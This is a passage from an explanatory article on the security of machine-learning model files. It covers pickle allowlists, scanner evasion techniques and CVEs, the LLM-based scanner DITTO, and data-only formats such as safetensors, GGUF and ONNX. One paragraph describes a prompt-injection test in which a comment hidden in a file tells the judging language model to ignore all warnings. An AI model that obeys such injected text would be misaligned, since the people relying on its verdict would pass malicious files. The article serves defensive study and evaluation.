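Under this policy a pickle may create a `Model` and call `read_weights_to_tensor`. Building a `Model` doesn't require `os.system`, so `os.system` is on neither list.

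When the user loads the file, PickleBall's loader replaces Python's pickle module and enforces the policy. The loader can create instances of classes on the import list, but REDUCE can call only what is on the invocation list. Because the loader identifies callables by name, an attacker could otherwise import a permitted class and rename it to match an entry on the invocation list. PickleBall prevents this by stopping the BUILD opcode from changing the attributes that hold an object's name and module.

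The import and invocation lists are separate because nobody can analyse Python code precisely without running it. A Python variable can hold objects of different types at different times, so PickleBall often permits more than a model needs. For the flair library, the tested models used 34 imports and PickleBall allowed 1,186, but it allowed only 62 invocations. An attacker therefore has far fewer options than the import list suggests, and most of PickleBall's protection comes from the invocation list.

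The analysis can also miss things that a harmless file needs. Some training programs attach extra information to a finished model, such as the optimiser's settings or the paths of output files, that isn't in the class definition. If a file tries to import something that is not on the list, PickleBall's loader substitutes a stub object and continues loading. The stub contains the missing callable's name but no working code, and it raises a security exception if anything calls it or reads from it. A model that never uses the extra information loads and runs normally. If an attacker has replaced one of the model's methods with a forbidden function, the program stops when the user first runs that method.

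### How well it worked

Kellas and colleagues tested PickleBall on 252 benign models made with 16 libraries and on 84 malicious ones. Earlier researchers had found 82 of the malicious files on Hugging Face, and the team made the other two to evade scanners. A benign model passed only if it loaded without an exception and produced the same output for a test input as it did when loaded with ordinary pickle.

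PickleBall and `weights_only` both blocked all 84 malicious models. PickleBall loaded 201 of the benign models (79.8%), and `weights_only` loaded 157 (62.3%). The difference comes from a few libraries.

| Library | Benign models tested | Loaded with `weights_only` | Loaded with PickleBall |
|---|---|---|---|
| flair | 18 | 0 | 17 |
| PyAnnote (audio) | 14 | 0 | 10 |
| YOLOv5 (object detection) | 12 | 0 | 4 |
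| YOLOv11 (object detection) | 51 | 0 | 15 |
| MeloTTS (speech) | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| The other eleven libraries | 149 | 149 | 149 |

PyTorch's short list was already enough for most of the libraries, so PickleBall's extra analysis gained nothing there. It made a large difference for flair and PyAnnote. The two MeloTTS failures happened because the library loads a second pickle while the model is running, and PickleBall's policy did not cover that file.

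A model that loads with stubs in place could have damage that a single test input would miss. This could apply to up to 46 models, the number that PickleBall loaded from flair, PyAnnote and the two YOLO libraries. Kellas and colleagues therefore ran these models on much larger sets of text, speech and images. The results matched those under ordinary pickle, and no stub raised an exception.

The YOLO models account for most of the failures. PickleBall rejected 36 of the 51 YOLOv11 models, which Kellas and colleagues attribute to inconsistent names. For example, a policy may permit `yolov5.models.common.Conv` while the file calls the same class `models.common.Conv`. Qin and colleagues instead attribute the failures to the models' reliance on customised or even potentially harmful callables, such as Python's `getattr`, to rebuild parts like the detection head.

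Each explanation may be true of some files, but they call for different remedies. A developer can fix a naming mismatch with a table of equivalent names. Permitting `getattr` is riskier. The function takes an object and a name and returns whatever the object holds under that name, so `getattr('abc', 'upper')` returns the function that converts the text to capitals. With a more powerful object, a file could use `getattr` to reach functions that the allowlist was meant to block.

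PickleBall loaded models 2.62% more slowly on average than the version of pickle written in Python. Python normally uses a faster version written in C, so the relative slowdown for users would probably be larger. The median delay was only 0.42 milliseconds per model. Producing a policy took a median of 14 seconds, and a library's maintainers could do it once per release and ship the policy with the library.

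PickleBall's process is not yet fully automatic. Kellas and colleagues had to edit the source code of five of the 16 libraries by hand, because their analysis tool could not read some newer Python features or type descriptions written in comments. PickleBall also relies on PyTorch's own hand-written `weights_only` list for the parts of PyTorch that the tool could not analyse.

### Getting past an allowlist

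An allowlist protects the user only if every file is checked against it. In April 2025, PyTorch's developers disclosed CVE-2025-32434, a flaw in versions up to 2.5.1 that let a malicious file run code even when the user had set `weights_only=True`. `torch.load` accepts several kinds of file, including TorchScript archives, which hold models compiled into PyTorch's own small programming language. The affected versions passed these archives to a separate loader that did not apply the pickle allowlist.

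PyTorch 2.6 closed this route by refusing TorchScript archives when `weights_only` is on. It came out in January, before the flaw was disclosed, so users who upgraded promptly were already safe. Users of older versions were exposed even if they had turned the restriction on. The developers treated the flaw as a vulnerability even though their policy describes models as programs, presumably because it broke a specific guarantee of `weights_only`. They could fix it without giving up the allowlist, as they could with the later CVE-2026-24747, a memory bug in the restricted loader.

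A harder problem is that an attacker might do harm through a loader that works as intended, by calling only permitted callables but in an unexpected order or with unexpected arguments. Kellas and colleagues compare this to return-to-libc attacks, in which an attacker who can't bring in new code chains together functions already in the program. They cite work by Huang and colleagues, who escaped from hand-written restricted loaders by stepping from a permitted object to the objects inside it. PickleBall and `weights_only` both block that technique, so an attacker would have to search the permitted callables by hand for something useful.

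PickleBall's perfect score against 84 malicious models is little help in judging this risk. Those files rely on functions such as `eval` and `system`, which no sensible policy would permit, and their makers were not trying to get past PickleBall. Kellas and colleagues know of no attack built entirely from permitted callables, but they don't claim that one is impossible. They leave it to future research whether PickleBall's policies or PyTorch's list would allow such an attack.

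## The view that bad files can be found by scanning

A scanner inspects a model file before anyone loads it and reports suspicious content, without changing the file or the loader. Publishers can keep uploading pickles, and users can keep loading them with whatever options their libraries need, including the flair and YOLO models that PyTorch's restricted loader refuses. A hub can also scan every upload, which helps people who have never heard of pickle. In *The Art of Hide and Seek*, Liu, Meng and colleagues (2025) found serious gaps in such scanners. They report that the industry nevertheless regards hub scanning as the most balanced compromise between security and usability, and they agree that it disturbs users very little.

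According to *Pickle Scanning*, Hugging Face already scans every file pushed to its hub with ClamAV, an open-source antivirus program. ClamAV does not recognise pickle exploits, so a second scan lists the callables that each pickle would import, and the hub shows the list next to the file with suspicious names highlighted. This second scan uses Python's `pickletools`, so nothing in the file runs. Hugging Face warns that the result is "not 100% foolproof". The company does not audit Python packages for safety and maintains its lists of safe and unsafe imports only on a best-effort basis.

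### How three scanners reach a verdict

The open-source scanners PickleScan, ModelScan and Fickling work in broadly the same way. Each reads a pickle's opcodes, collects the names of the callables that the pickle would import, and compares them with a list. The scanners differ mainly in how they treat names that aren't on the list.

| Scanner | Kind of list | Result for `os.system` | Result for an unlisted callable |
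|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | Denylist | Reported | Passed |
| PickleScan | Denylist and allowlist | Marked as dangerous | Marked as suspicious, for the user to judge |
| Fickling | Allowlist | Reported | Reported |

ModelScan comes from the security company Protect AI. Hugging Face uses PickleScan for its own pickle scans.

Developers of these tools disagree about whether allowlists or denylists are better. The security company Trail of Bits, which develops Fickling, argues in *Fickling’s new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) that a denylist can't work well because its maintainers would have to find every dangerous function in virtually every Python library. JFrog, which sells a scanning service, defends denylists in *PyTorch Users at Risk* (2025). It says that an overly strict allowlist slows development and tempts developers to switch it off, and that a denylist maintained by a full-time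 research team strikes a better balance. JFrog has a commercial interest in this conclusion, but flair's developers did switch off PyTorch's allowlist because it refused their models.

Trail of Bits tried to build an allowlist that would not provoke this. Its researchers collected 3,000 pickle files from the most popular Hugging Face repositories, looked at what they import, and listed the harmless imports. To count as harmless, an import must not

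- execute code or lead to its execution,
- read or change the attributes or items of objects,
- import other objects or get hold of objects that Python has already loaded, or
- start another round of deserialisation.

The second rule excludes `getattr`, which the YOLO models need. In a test by Trail of Bits, Fickling caught all the malicious files and passed 99% of the clean ones. But Trail of Bits made the malicious files by inserting payloads into files from the clean set, so the test gives little evidence of how well Fickling would work against an attacker who studies the list first.

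By contrast, Qin and colleagues found that Fickling raised a false alarm on 99.5% of the harmless files it scanned. They used its default allowlist, which permits only a few of Python's built-in types, such as `set` and `bool`, whereas Trail of Bits had tested the longer list for machine learning. Anyone who tries Fickling should therefore check which list is active. Trail of Bits offers the longer list as a one-line addition to a program, which makes Fickling check every import while the file loads and so act as a restricted loader rather than a scanner.

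### Streams that the scanner never reads

A scanner has to find the pickle stream before it can check its imports. Frameworks put pickles inside archives, compress them, or nest one archive in another, and the scanner has to unpack them exactly as the framework's loader does. Otherwise the loader may execute a stream that the scanner never read.

In January 2025 the security company ReversingLabs reported two malicious models on Hugging Face that the hub's scanner, PickleScan, had not marked as unsafe. Both contained a reverse shell that adapted to the victim's operating system. Their makers had compressed them in the 7z format instead of PyTorch's usual ZIP, which is probably why PickleScan did not flag them. The 7z compression also prevented `torch.load` from opening them directly, so a victim would have had to unpack them first. ReversingLabs, which named the technique nullifAI, thought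 the models looked more like a trial of the method than a finished attack. Hugging Face removed them in less than 24 hours.

Liu and colleagues then searched systematically for such gaps, including ones that need no help from the victim. They started from the documented loading functions of popular frameworks and used CodeQL, a tool for analysing source code, to trace which of these functions eventually call pickle. They read the code along each path by hand and built a test file to confirm that the path worked. They found 22 loading paths in five frameworks: NumPy, Joblib, PyTorch, TensorFlow with Keras, and NeMo, Nvidia's toolkit for speech and language models. Some of the paths are ordinary, such as a pickle in a ZIP archive. Others are left over from older versions, such as PyTorch's support for reading models from TAR archives, a format it stopped writing years ago.

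To test whether scanners cover these paths, Liu and colleagues put a call to `os.system`, the most recognisable payload they could think of, into a file for each path. Any scanner that found the stream should have flagged it. They tried PickleScan, ModelScan, Hugging Face's own version of PickleScan, and Protect AI's online scanner, which also runs on Hugging Face. All four missed the payload on 19 of the 22 paths. Protect AI's scanner did best, with full or partial coverage of the other three.

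The framework developers could close some of these paths, and a few did. Keras's developers removed one that led through NumPy archives. TorchServe's maintainers replied that the path in their software was an intended feature. Nvidia closed one of two paths in NeMo but postponed work on the other for a year, because it could not fix it "without rendering the application unusable". Scanner developers therefore have to keep up with loading code that other people write and change. Protect AI upgraded its online scanner after the researchers reported some of the gaps.

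A misleading file extension can cause a scanner to miss malicious code. PickleScan used to choose its parser by the file's extension, whereas PyTorch checks the contents. If a plain pickle had a PyTorch archive's extension, PickleScan tried to read it as an archive, failed, and left the pickle unscanned. This flaw, CVE-2025-10155, was one of three that JFrog reported to PickleScan's maintainers in June 2025. Version 0.0.31, released on 2 September, fixed all three, and JFrog described them in detail that December.

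Scanners can also overlook files in formats they do not support. Casey and colleagues checked 13,466 files in formats they class as unsafe and found that Hugging Face's scanner had flagged 38% of them. Many of the unflagged files were in formats the scanner did not cover, such as NumPy's and ONNX, though 3,160 were PyTorch files. Very few of the 13,466 files were malicious, so the 38% measures the scanner's coverage, not the share of attacks it caught.

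### Errors that stop the scanner but not the loader

The pickle streams in the nullifAI files also broke off soon after the malicious call. A loader would already have started the reverse shell by the time it reached the damage, but PickleScan stopped scanning a damaged stream without reporting the dangerous functions that came before the break.

ReversingLabs confirmed this with two harmless files. One was a pickle that writes a short text to disk, and the other was a copy with one invalid byte near the end. PickleScan warned about the intact file, as expected. For the damaged copy, it reported an error but no dangerous function, yet loading that copy still wrote the text to disk. Hugging Face later changed PickleScan so that it also detects threats in broken pickles.

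Other kinds of damage have the same effect. Liu and colleagues looked for places where unusual input causes an error in the code of PickleScan, ModelScan and the Python module that both use to read ZIP archives. For each one, they tried to build a file that stops the scanner but still loads in the framework. They found nine such cases, seven of which got past all four scanners. Six came from the ZIP module, which is stricter than PyTorch's archive reader. In another case, PickleScan and ModelScan searched the wrong stretch of the stream for the names that STACK_GLOBAL needs, found one name instead of two, and stopped.

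The second flaw JFrog reported, CVE-2025-10156, is of this type. For each file inside it, a ZIP archive stores a checksum, a number used to detect whether the file's contents have changed. PickleScan stopped with an error if a checksum was wrong, but PyTorch's standard builds do not verify checksums, so they load the model anyway.

To counter this group of attacks, JFrog recommends that an organisation treat a failed scan as a failed test and remove the model, so that an attacker gains nothing by making the scanner crash. The rule would also penalise honest publishers. When Qin and colleagues surveyed popular new repositories, Hugging Face had no valid scan result for 685 of the 9,544 pickle files, or about 7%. They inspected all 685 and found nothing malicious, but a hub that followed the rule would have blocked them all. An organisation that takes in a few dozen models a year can adopt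 such a rule much more easily than a hub can.

### Functions that no list mentions

A denylist also fails when the attacker calls a dangerous function that isn't on it. The obvious ones, such as `eval` and `os.system`, are few and well known, but many library functions pass their arguments to one of these, often for a legitimate purpose such as evaluating a formula. A pickle can call the library function instead, so a name like `eval` never appears in the file.

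Liu and colleagues looked for such functions in Python's standard library and in the popular packages NumPy, SymPy and Pandas. PyTorch depends on NumPy and SymPy, so most victims would have both. The researchers wrote a program that follows data through each function and keeps only those in which a caller's argument can reach a dangerous operation. This cut about 1,800 candidates to 447. A large language model then wrote a test call for each, ran it, and used any error message to correct it. The researchers checked the 108 calls that seemed to work and confirmed 104. They found another 29 functions by hand.

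Of the 133 functions found in total, 68 let an attacker run arbitrary code, and most of the rest read or write files. Protect AI's online scanner missed 89% of the 133, and the other three scanners missed nearly all of them. A language model did most of the work of finding the functions. The scanners are freely available, so an attacker can test a file against them before uploading it. Adding the 133 names to a denylist would therefore help only until someone found more such functions in a fourth package.

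Matching a file against the denylist can also fail. PickleScan's denylist included `asyncio`, a standard Python module that can start other programs. But the scanner compared full module names, so a function from a module inside `asyncio` did not match, and PickleScan marked it as suspicious instead of dangerous. This was the third flaw JFrog reported, and its public record, MITRE's *CVE-2025-10157* (2025), appeared two weeks after the fix. Qin and colleagues' registry attack hides the name more thoroughly, because the stream imports the callable by a code number. ModelScan flagged neither of their test files. Fickling crashed on both because of a parsing bug. PickleScan flagged both, but only because it did not recognize the module that holds the registry.

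Nearly all the functions in Liu and colleagues' test got past PickleScan, yet Qin and colleagues found that it missed none of the malicious files it managed to scan. The results differ partly because most of the files in Qin and colleagues' test call well-known functions. The two teams also seem to have counted detections differently. Liu and colleagues apparently did not count an import as detected if PickleScan merely listed it for the user to judge, whereas Qin and colleagues counted it as a detection when PickleScan flagged a module it did not recognize.

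The protection that the label "suspicious" gives depends on how users respond to it. Liu and colleagues expect a "cry wolf" effect, in which users see the warning on so many harmless models that they stop reading it. Those who do read it see a list of function names, and many of the 133 functions have names that sound routine.

### Judging each call in context

Qin and colleagues built their scanner, DITTO, on the idea that a callable's name is not enough to judge a file malicious. Harmless YOLO models and malicious files can both use `getattr`, for example. All three older scanners flag both kinds of file, and a scanner that ignored `getattr` would pass both. DITTO tries to tell them apart by working out what the stream does with the function after importing it.

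DITTO first hands the file to the framework's own loading function, such as `torch.load`, but replaces the pickle machine inside it. The framework unpacks the archives and finds the stream as usual, so the scanner reads the same stream that the loader would execute. DITTO then goes through the opcodes in order and carries out the harmless ones. For imports, calls and alterations that involve anything outside PyTorch's `weights_only` allowlist, it only records what would have happened and puts a placeholder on the stack.

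In the 25-byte pickle that measures the length of a text, the function `len` is not on PyTorch's allowlist, so at GLOBAL the emulator would push a placeholder and record "import `len` from `builtins`". It would handle the marker, the text and the tuple normally. At REDUCE it would push a second placeholder and record "call the first placeholder with `'abc'`", without measuring the text. A file that runs a shell command would leave similar records with a different name and argument, and those differences are the evidence for the verdict.

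In the team's tests, a real model left an average of 2,995 such notes. DITTO starts from the risky operations, traces back everything they depend on, and discards the rest, leaving an average of 404. For one malicious file from Hugging Face, it kept only the import of `eval` and its call on a piece of program text, two notes out of 258. A large language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash by default, then reads the remaining notes and labels the file "likely benign" or "likely malicious" with a short explanation.

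Qin and colleagues compared the four scanners on PickleBench, a collection of 959 harmless and 92 malicious files. The F1 score in the last column combines the share of malicious files that a scanner catches with the share of its alarms that are correct, and a perfect scanner scores 1.

| Scanner | Files scanned successfully | False alarms among harmless files | Malicious files missed | Seconds per file | F1 |
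|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ModelScan | 79.3% | 4.9% | 8.4% | 0.16 | 0.776 |
| PickleScan | 98.3% | 28.7% | 0% | 0.21 | 0.382 |
| Fickling (default list) | 98.9% | 99.5% | 1.2% | 0.25 | 0.147 |
| DITTO | 100% | 0.7% | 0% | 4.21 | 0.966 |

The false-alarm and miss rates cover only the files that each scanner could read. ModelScan failed on a fifth of the collection, and those failures do not lower its F1 score, so its second place overstates how well it performed.

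DITTO's result also needs some caution. Its developers assembled the benchmark themselves, and they made nine of the 92 malicious files to demonstrate weaknesses that DITTO was designed to fix. Most of the others come from the set that Kellas and colleagues used to test PickleBall. The benchmark includes loading-path tricks from Liu and colleagues but not their 133 functions, which would be a harder test. DITTO would record a call to one of these functions, since none should be on PyTorch's allowlist, but the language model would still have to recognise that the call is dangerous. The developers did correct the label of one of the 84 files that Kellas and colleagues had counted as malicious, after inspecting it and running it in a sandbox showed that it was harmless.

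DITTO's accuracy depends heavily on the language model it uses. When the researchers replaced the default with GPT-4.1-nano, DITTO missed 24 of the 92 malicious files. According to Qin and colleagues, these were obvious demonstrations that, for example, print a message through a system command, and the model seems to have passed them as safe because they did no damage. With Gemini-3.1-flash-lite, DITTO made no mistakes. Its score therefore partly reflects the language model, and an organisation that swaps in a cheaper one would have to repeat the test.

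Even the default model is not fully consistent. It raised 20 false alarms over three runs, and in seven of these its verdict contradicted its reasoning. The other 13 came from traces that contained too little information to show that the file was harmless.

An attacker could also put instructions to the language model in the file, because text from the file can end up in the notes the model reads. The researchers tested this once by hiding a malicious call among more than 800 harmless notes and adding a comment that instructed the model to ignore all warnings. The model still caught the call. One test is weak evidence, and the researchers concede that more sophisticated attacks might succeed. DITTO keeps the notes, so a human reviewer can check the evidence behind a verdict without parsing the file again.

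DITTO usually chooses the loading function by the file's extension, so its result holds only if the user loads the file with the same function. It also uses the framework's own code to unpack the file, and a memory bug in that code could harm the machine that runs the scan, so it would be sensible to run DITTO in a sandbox too.

### How common malicious files are

A scanner's value depends on how many of the files it checks are malicious. Counts of malicious files are hard to compare because some include everything that looks suspicious. Casey and colleagues counted suspicious and malicious files separately. They loaded 12,973 model files in a container and recorded which functions and system calls each one made. Their tool flagged 86 files as suspicious. They read the records and found that 72 of these had only opened a network connection to the same machine and closed it again. The other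 14, about 11 in 10,000 of the files loaded, met the paper's definition of malicious.

The 14 malicious files were not equally harmful. Nine opened a connection through which an outsider could control the machine, and all nine used the same code with different addresses. Three opened a web browser and printed a message, one listed the files in a folder, and one printed "pwnd!". The researchers think the people behind these five were trying out the technique. Without those five files, the rate falls to about 7 in 10,000. The researchers also inspected a random sample of 383 models by hand and found nothing malicious that the tool had missed.

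Digregorio and colleagues cite a count of 91 malicious models over three months, which shows that hostile uploads keep arriving but not what share of the hub's files is malicious.

The 2026 figures come from the survey of popular new repositories by Qin and colleagues. Hugging Face had valid scan results for 8,859 of the files suspected of using pickle. It rated 5,840 as safe, marked 2,998 with "caution" and called 21 "unsafe". The researchers examined all 21 "unsafe" files and found them all harmless; most were fine-tuned YOLO models that use `getattr`. Counting every file marked "caution" or "unsafe" as a threat would class about a third of the 8,859 files as dangerous.

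The survey found no attack in the 706 files it inspected, including the 685 without a scan result. Even if these files were a random sample, that result would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 40 malicious files in 10,000. The sample was not random, and it probably understates the danger on the hub as a whole, because hubs delete malicious files once they find them and a hostile upload seldom reaches the survey's threshold of 1,000 downloads a month. The reverse shell that Ali and Case found had only 108.

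Hugging Face distinguishes suspicious code from malicious code. Its *Third-party scanner*, which introduces a JFrog scanner that also runs on the hub, states that code inside model weights "is not always malicious". JFrog's scanner therefore checks any code it finds for signs of malicious use before reporting the file.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose that 5 in every 10,000 files are malicious, which is somewhat below the rate that Casey and colleagues measured. A scanner's false-alarm rate applies to the 9,995 harmless files. PickleScan wrongly flagged 177 of the 706 harmless files in the survey, or 25.1%. At that rate, it would raise about 2,500 false alarms. At DITTO's rate of 0.7%, there would be about 70.

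The table repeats the sum for the other two scanners and assumes, generously, that each one catches all five malicious files.

| Scanner | False-alarm rate | False alarms in 10,000 files | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| PickleScan | 25.1% | about 2,500 | 1 in 500 |
| ModelScan | 4.9% | about 490 | 1 in 99 |
| Fickling (list for machine learning) | 1% | about 100 | 1 in 21 |
| DITTO | 0.7% | about 70 | 1 in 15 |

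If a reviewer needs ten minutes for each alarm, checking PickleScan's alarms would take more than 400 hours and checking DITTO's about 12. Nobody is likely to check all of PickleScan's properly, and a user who has seen several hundred harmless files flagged has good reason to expect the next one to be harmless too. Checking DITTO's is manageable, although 14 out of 15 of its alarms would still be false.

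By the same arithmetic, DITTO's F1 score would be much lower on a real hub. Almost 9% of the files in PickleBench are malicious, so nearly all of DITTO's alarms there are correct. If 5 files in 10,000 were malicious and DITTO's error rates stayed the same, its F1 score would drop from 0.966 to about 0.125.

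## The view that a model file should hold only data

Supporters of data-only formats want publishers to stop putting code in model files, rather than rely on scanners to work out what that code would do. They argue that weights are arrays of numbers, so a file needs to store only each array's bytes, name, shape and number type, and doesn't need to specify any function calls to rebuild it. A format limited to this data has no equivalent of pickle's GLOBAL and REDUCE opcodes, so it gives an attacker no instruction to misuse.

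Hugging Face designed the safetensors format on this principle and released it in September 2022. EleutherAI, a research group that trains open language models, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion, joined in promoting it. EleutherAI's post *Audit shows that safetensors is safe and ready to become the default* presents their joint argument that the format is needed because anyone can upload to Hugging Face's hub and few machine learning practitioners know that a pickle file can be used to take over their computer. The post also acknowledges that Hugging Face can do no more about existing PyTorch files than flag suspicious ones. The three organisations therefore planned to make safetensors the default format for saved models.

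A parser for a data-only format can still contain a memory bug, so the developers of safetensors also wanted the format to be simple. *Crate safetensors*, Hugging Face's documentation for the library, compares the format with HDF5, an older scientific format that Keras used for years. HDF5 also stores data, but its library has about 210,000 lines of code and a history of memory bugs. The safetensors library had about 400 lines at the time of that comparison.

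### A safetensors file byte by byte

A safetensors file has three parts: the length of the header, the header itself, and the numbers. The following program saves a two-by-two tensor named `w`:

```
import torch
from safetensors.torch import save_file

w = torch.tensor([[1.0, 2.0], [3.0, 4.0]])
save_file({"w": w}, "w.safetensors")
```

The header is a line of JSON:

```
{"w":{"dtype":"F32","shape":[2,2],"data_offsets":[0,16]}}
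```

`F32` means 32-bit floating-point numbers, which take four bytes each. The two offsets mark where the tensor's data starts and ends, counted from the first byte after the header. The header text is 57 bytes long, and the library adds seven spaces to bring it to 64, a multiple of eight, so that the numbers begin at a position the processor can read efficiently. With 8 bytes for the length and 16 for the numbers, the file is 88 bytes.

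| Position in the file | Bytes | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0–7 | `40 00 00 00 00 00 00 00` | Header length, 64 (hexadecimal 40), lowest byte first |
| 8–64 | The JSON text | Name, type, shape and offsets of `w` |
| 65–71 | Seven spaces | Padding |
| 72–75 | `00 00 80 3F` | 1.0 |
| 76–79 | `00 00 00 40` | 2.0 |
| 80–83 | `00 00 40 40` | 3.0 |
| 84–87 | `00 00 80 40` | 4.0 |

A real model's header has hundreds or thousands of such entries. It may also contain a `__metadata__` entry for notes, such as the name of the training program. Every value in that entry must be plain text.

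### What the loader refuses

The loader reads the first eight bytes and rejects the file if they give a header length of more than 100 MB. It then parses the JSON and goes through the tensors in order of their offsets. The first tensor must start at 0, and each later one must start where the previous one ended. For each tensor, the loader multiplies the dimensions by the size of one number and checks that the result matches the offsets. For `w`, the result is 2 × 2 × 4 = 16, which matches. The last tensor must end at the last byte of the file.

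| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| The header is at most 100 MB | A huge JSON text that ties up the machine |
| Tensors do not overlap | A small file that fills the memory by listing the same bytes many times |
| Tensors leave no gaps | Hidden data between the tensors |
| Shape and type match the offsets | A tensor that claims more numbers than the file contains for it |
| The tensors fill the file exactly | A second file appended to the first, or reads past the end of a file that is too short |
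| No name occurs twice | Two parsers loading different tensors from the same file |

Without the ban on overlaps, a 1 GB file could list the same gigabyte under a hundred names and take up 100 GB once a program copied each tensor into memory.

The rules on gaps and file length are meant to prevent polyglots, files that are valid in two formats at once. Without these rules, an attacker could append a ZIP archive to a safetensors file, because ZIP readers accept a file with other data in front of the archive. One program would then load the file as weights and another would open it as an archive. The rules do not prevent every polyglot, although Hugging Face's documentation treats them as a complete solution. The library does not check the values in a tensor, so an attacker could still declare the archive's bytes to be a tensor of small integers, but that tensor would appear in the header,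 where a loader that expects particular names can detect it.

Parsers handle duplicate names differently. Hugging Face's library rejects them, but Python's built-in JSON parser keeps the last entry with a given name, and a popular parser for the Go language uses the first. Someone who inspects a file with one program could therefore see different weights from those another program loads. According to the documentation, other safetensors parsers may not reject duplicates.

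### Why speed helped

Safetensors files load quickly because the numbers have the same layout on disk as in memory. The loader can use memory mapping, in which the operating system makes a file appear as part of the program's memory and reads each piece from disk only when the program uses it. An array can then refer directly to the mapped bytes without decoding or copying them.

The offsets also let a program fetch one tensor, or part of one, without reading the rest. This helps when several GPUs share a model, because each uses only its own portion of the weights. Hugging Face reports that loading the large language model BLOOM onto eight GPUs took 45 seconds with safetensors and ten minutes with ordinary PyTorch files.

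EleutherAI's post claims that safetensors files load about 100 times faster on a CPU. Part of that gain probably comes from postponing disk reads, since a memory-mapped load can finish before most of the weights have been read. For GPUs, Hugging Face claims only that safetensors is at least as fast as PyTorch's format.

Faster loading gave people a reason to switch to safetensors even if they were not worried about attacks. In one discussion on the hub, a developer asked why anyone should use the format, and another replied that faster loading in their image-generation program mattered more than the precaution. Restricted loaders and scanners add a check but don't benefit the user unless there is an attack.

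### The audit of March 2023

A format that people adopt for its safety needs an independent review. EleutherAI hired Trail of Bits to review the safetensors library, and two consultants examined it from 20 to 24 March 2023. *Safetensors Library Security Assessment* (Dahlgren, Hussain and colleagues, 2023) reported ten findings, none of high severity.

| Finding | Severity | Hugging Face's response |
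|---|---|---|
| The loader does not compare the offsets with the file's size | Medium | Refuses files with extra data at the end |
| The calculation of a tensor's size can overflow | Medium | Checks for overflow |
| Too few tests use hostile files | Medium | Added tests and checks |
| Requests for part of a tensor can exceed its shape | Low | Checks the request against the shape |
| The format leaves details of the JSON open | Low | Improved the documentation |
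| Python dependencies have no fixed versions | Low | Set the versions |
| The loader accepts tensors with no numbers in them | Informational | Made a fix, then withdrew it |
| Saving can crash if the notes do not convert to JSON | Informational | Removed the unchecked step |
| The loader accepts infinity and "not a number" as values | Informational | Documented the behaviour |
| The script that converts PyTorch files loads pickle without restrictions | Undetermined | Added a warning and a request for confirmation |

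Some of the checks described above therefore exist only because of the audit. To demonstrate the first finding, the auditors made their report a polyglot. It is both a PDF and a ZIP archive containing four example files, each valid as safetensors and in one other format.

The overflow shows why even a short parser needs care. Suppose a header describes a tensor with two dimensions of 2³² each. Their product is 2⁶⁴, one more than the largest number a 64-bit integer can hold, so the result wraps round to zero. The old loader would have calculated that the tensor needed no bytes, and offsets of 0 and 0 would have passed the check. A program that then tried to use part of the tensor would have stopped with an error rather than read outside its memory, because Hugging Face wrote the library in Rust.

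On 26 April, the auditors reviewed the fixes and marked nine of the ten findings as resolved. The tenth concerned empty tensors, which PyTorch itself produces, so rejecting them would have broken harmless models. Some findings were resolved without making the code stricter. Hugging Face documented the JSON details and the unusual values, and added a warning about the conversion script.

According to EleutherAI's post, the audit found no critical flaw leading to arbitrary code execution. This is accurate for reading safetensors files, but the conversion script allowed arbitrary code execution because it had to open the original pickle file first. Security researchers later showed that the same weakness could be used to hijack Hugging Face's online conversion service.

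Two weeks of work on one version of one library cannot show that safetensors is free of flaws, and Dahlgren and colleagues say that their list should not be taken as comprehensive. They did not test other programs that read the format with their own code, or anything Hugging Face has added since. Hugging Face has not followed most of their advice on the format, which was to add a signature (fixed opening bytes that identify the format) and a version number, and eventually to replace the JSON header with a binary one. The documented format still has a JSON header and no signature or version number, although the header must now begin with an opening brace. Making these changes now would break far more existing files than it would have in 2023.

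### GGUF and its metadata

The developers of llama.cpp and related programs created GGUF to hold everything needed to run a model in a single file. They also wanted the format to have good support for weights compressed to about four bits each, and to be readable by a C program without extra libraries. According to Debian's *gguf.md*, a copy of the official specification, a GGUF file consists of a header, metadata, a table of tensors, padding and the weights.

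The file below shows the layout with the same tensor `w`. Its only metadata entry names the architecture; a usable language model would need many more.

| Part | Position in the file | Content |
|---|---|---|
| Header | 0–23 | The letters `GGUF`, version 3, the number of tensors (1) and the number of metadata entries (1) |
| Metadata | 24–68 | `general.architecture`, its type (text) and its value, `llama` |
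| Tensor table | 69–109 | The name `w`, two dimensions of size 2, the number type, and offset 0 |
| Padding | 110–127 | Zeros, up to the next multiple of 32 |
| Weights | 128–143 | The four numbers |

GGUF files begin with a signature and a version number, which the auditors recommended adding to safetensors. If a safetensors loader opened a version 3 GGUF file by mistake, it would read the first eight bytes as a header length of about 14 billion bytes and reject the file for exceeding the 100 MB header limit.

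Besides weights, a GGUF file holds metadata that gives the model's dimensions, the number of layers and the length of text the model can handle, and usually includes the tokenizer's whole vocabulary. The metadata can also include the chat template, a small program that GGUF stores as text. The file names the model's architecture but does not contain its computation, so llama.cpp must already have code for that architecture. The specification mentions a stored computation graph only as a possible future extension. Adding one would let GGUF files describe new architectures, but llama.cpp would then have to treat part of each file as a program.

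GGUF's metadata makes it harder to parse safely than safetensors. Each string has its own length, each list has a length and a type, and lists can contain other lists, so a parser has many more values to check.

### ONNX and the files beside it

ONNX stores the computation as a graph, as TensorFlow's SavedModel does. Unlike TensorFlow's operations, the standard ONNX operators only compute with the values they receive. An ONNX graph can contain loops and conditions and is a program in that sense, but no standard operator can read the user's documents.

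A graph may also name custom operators, but these work only if the user has installed a library that implements them. The danger is that a publisher may ask the user to install one. Kellas and colleagues say that someone could abuse operations ONNX permits in specific settings, but they know of no real attack that has.

External data is the weakness that has produced actual vulnerabilities. ONNX uses Protobuf, Google's format for structured data, which limits a file to 2 GB, so publishers of larger models keep the weights in separate files, and the ONNX file gives the path to each one. If the loader does not check that path, an attacker can set it to any file the user can read, and the loader will read that file into memory as weights. HiddenLayer's *SAI Security Advisory* (2024) demonstrates this with a model whose tensors, when printed, contained a password from another file.

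ONNX's developers wrote a function to keep external files inside the model's folder. GitLab's *CVE-2026-34447* (2026) explains that the function rejected empty and absolute paths but still followed symbolic links, which are small files that redirect to another location. An attacker who got such a link into the model's folder could use it to reach a file outside. A related record, OSV's *CVE-2026-27489* (2026), also describes an escape through symbolic links, which the developers fixed in version 1.21.0.

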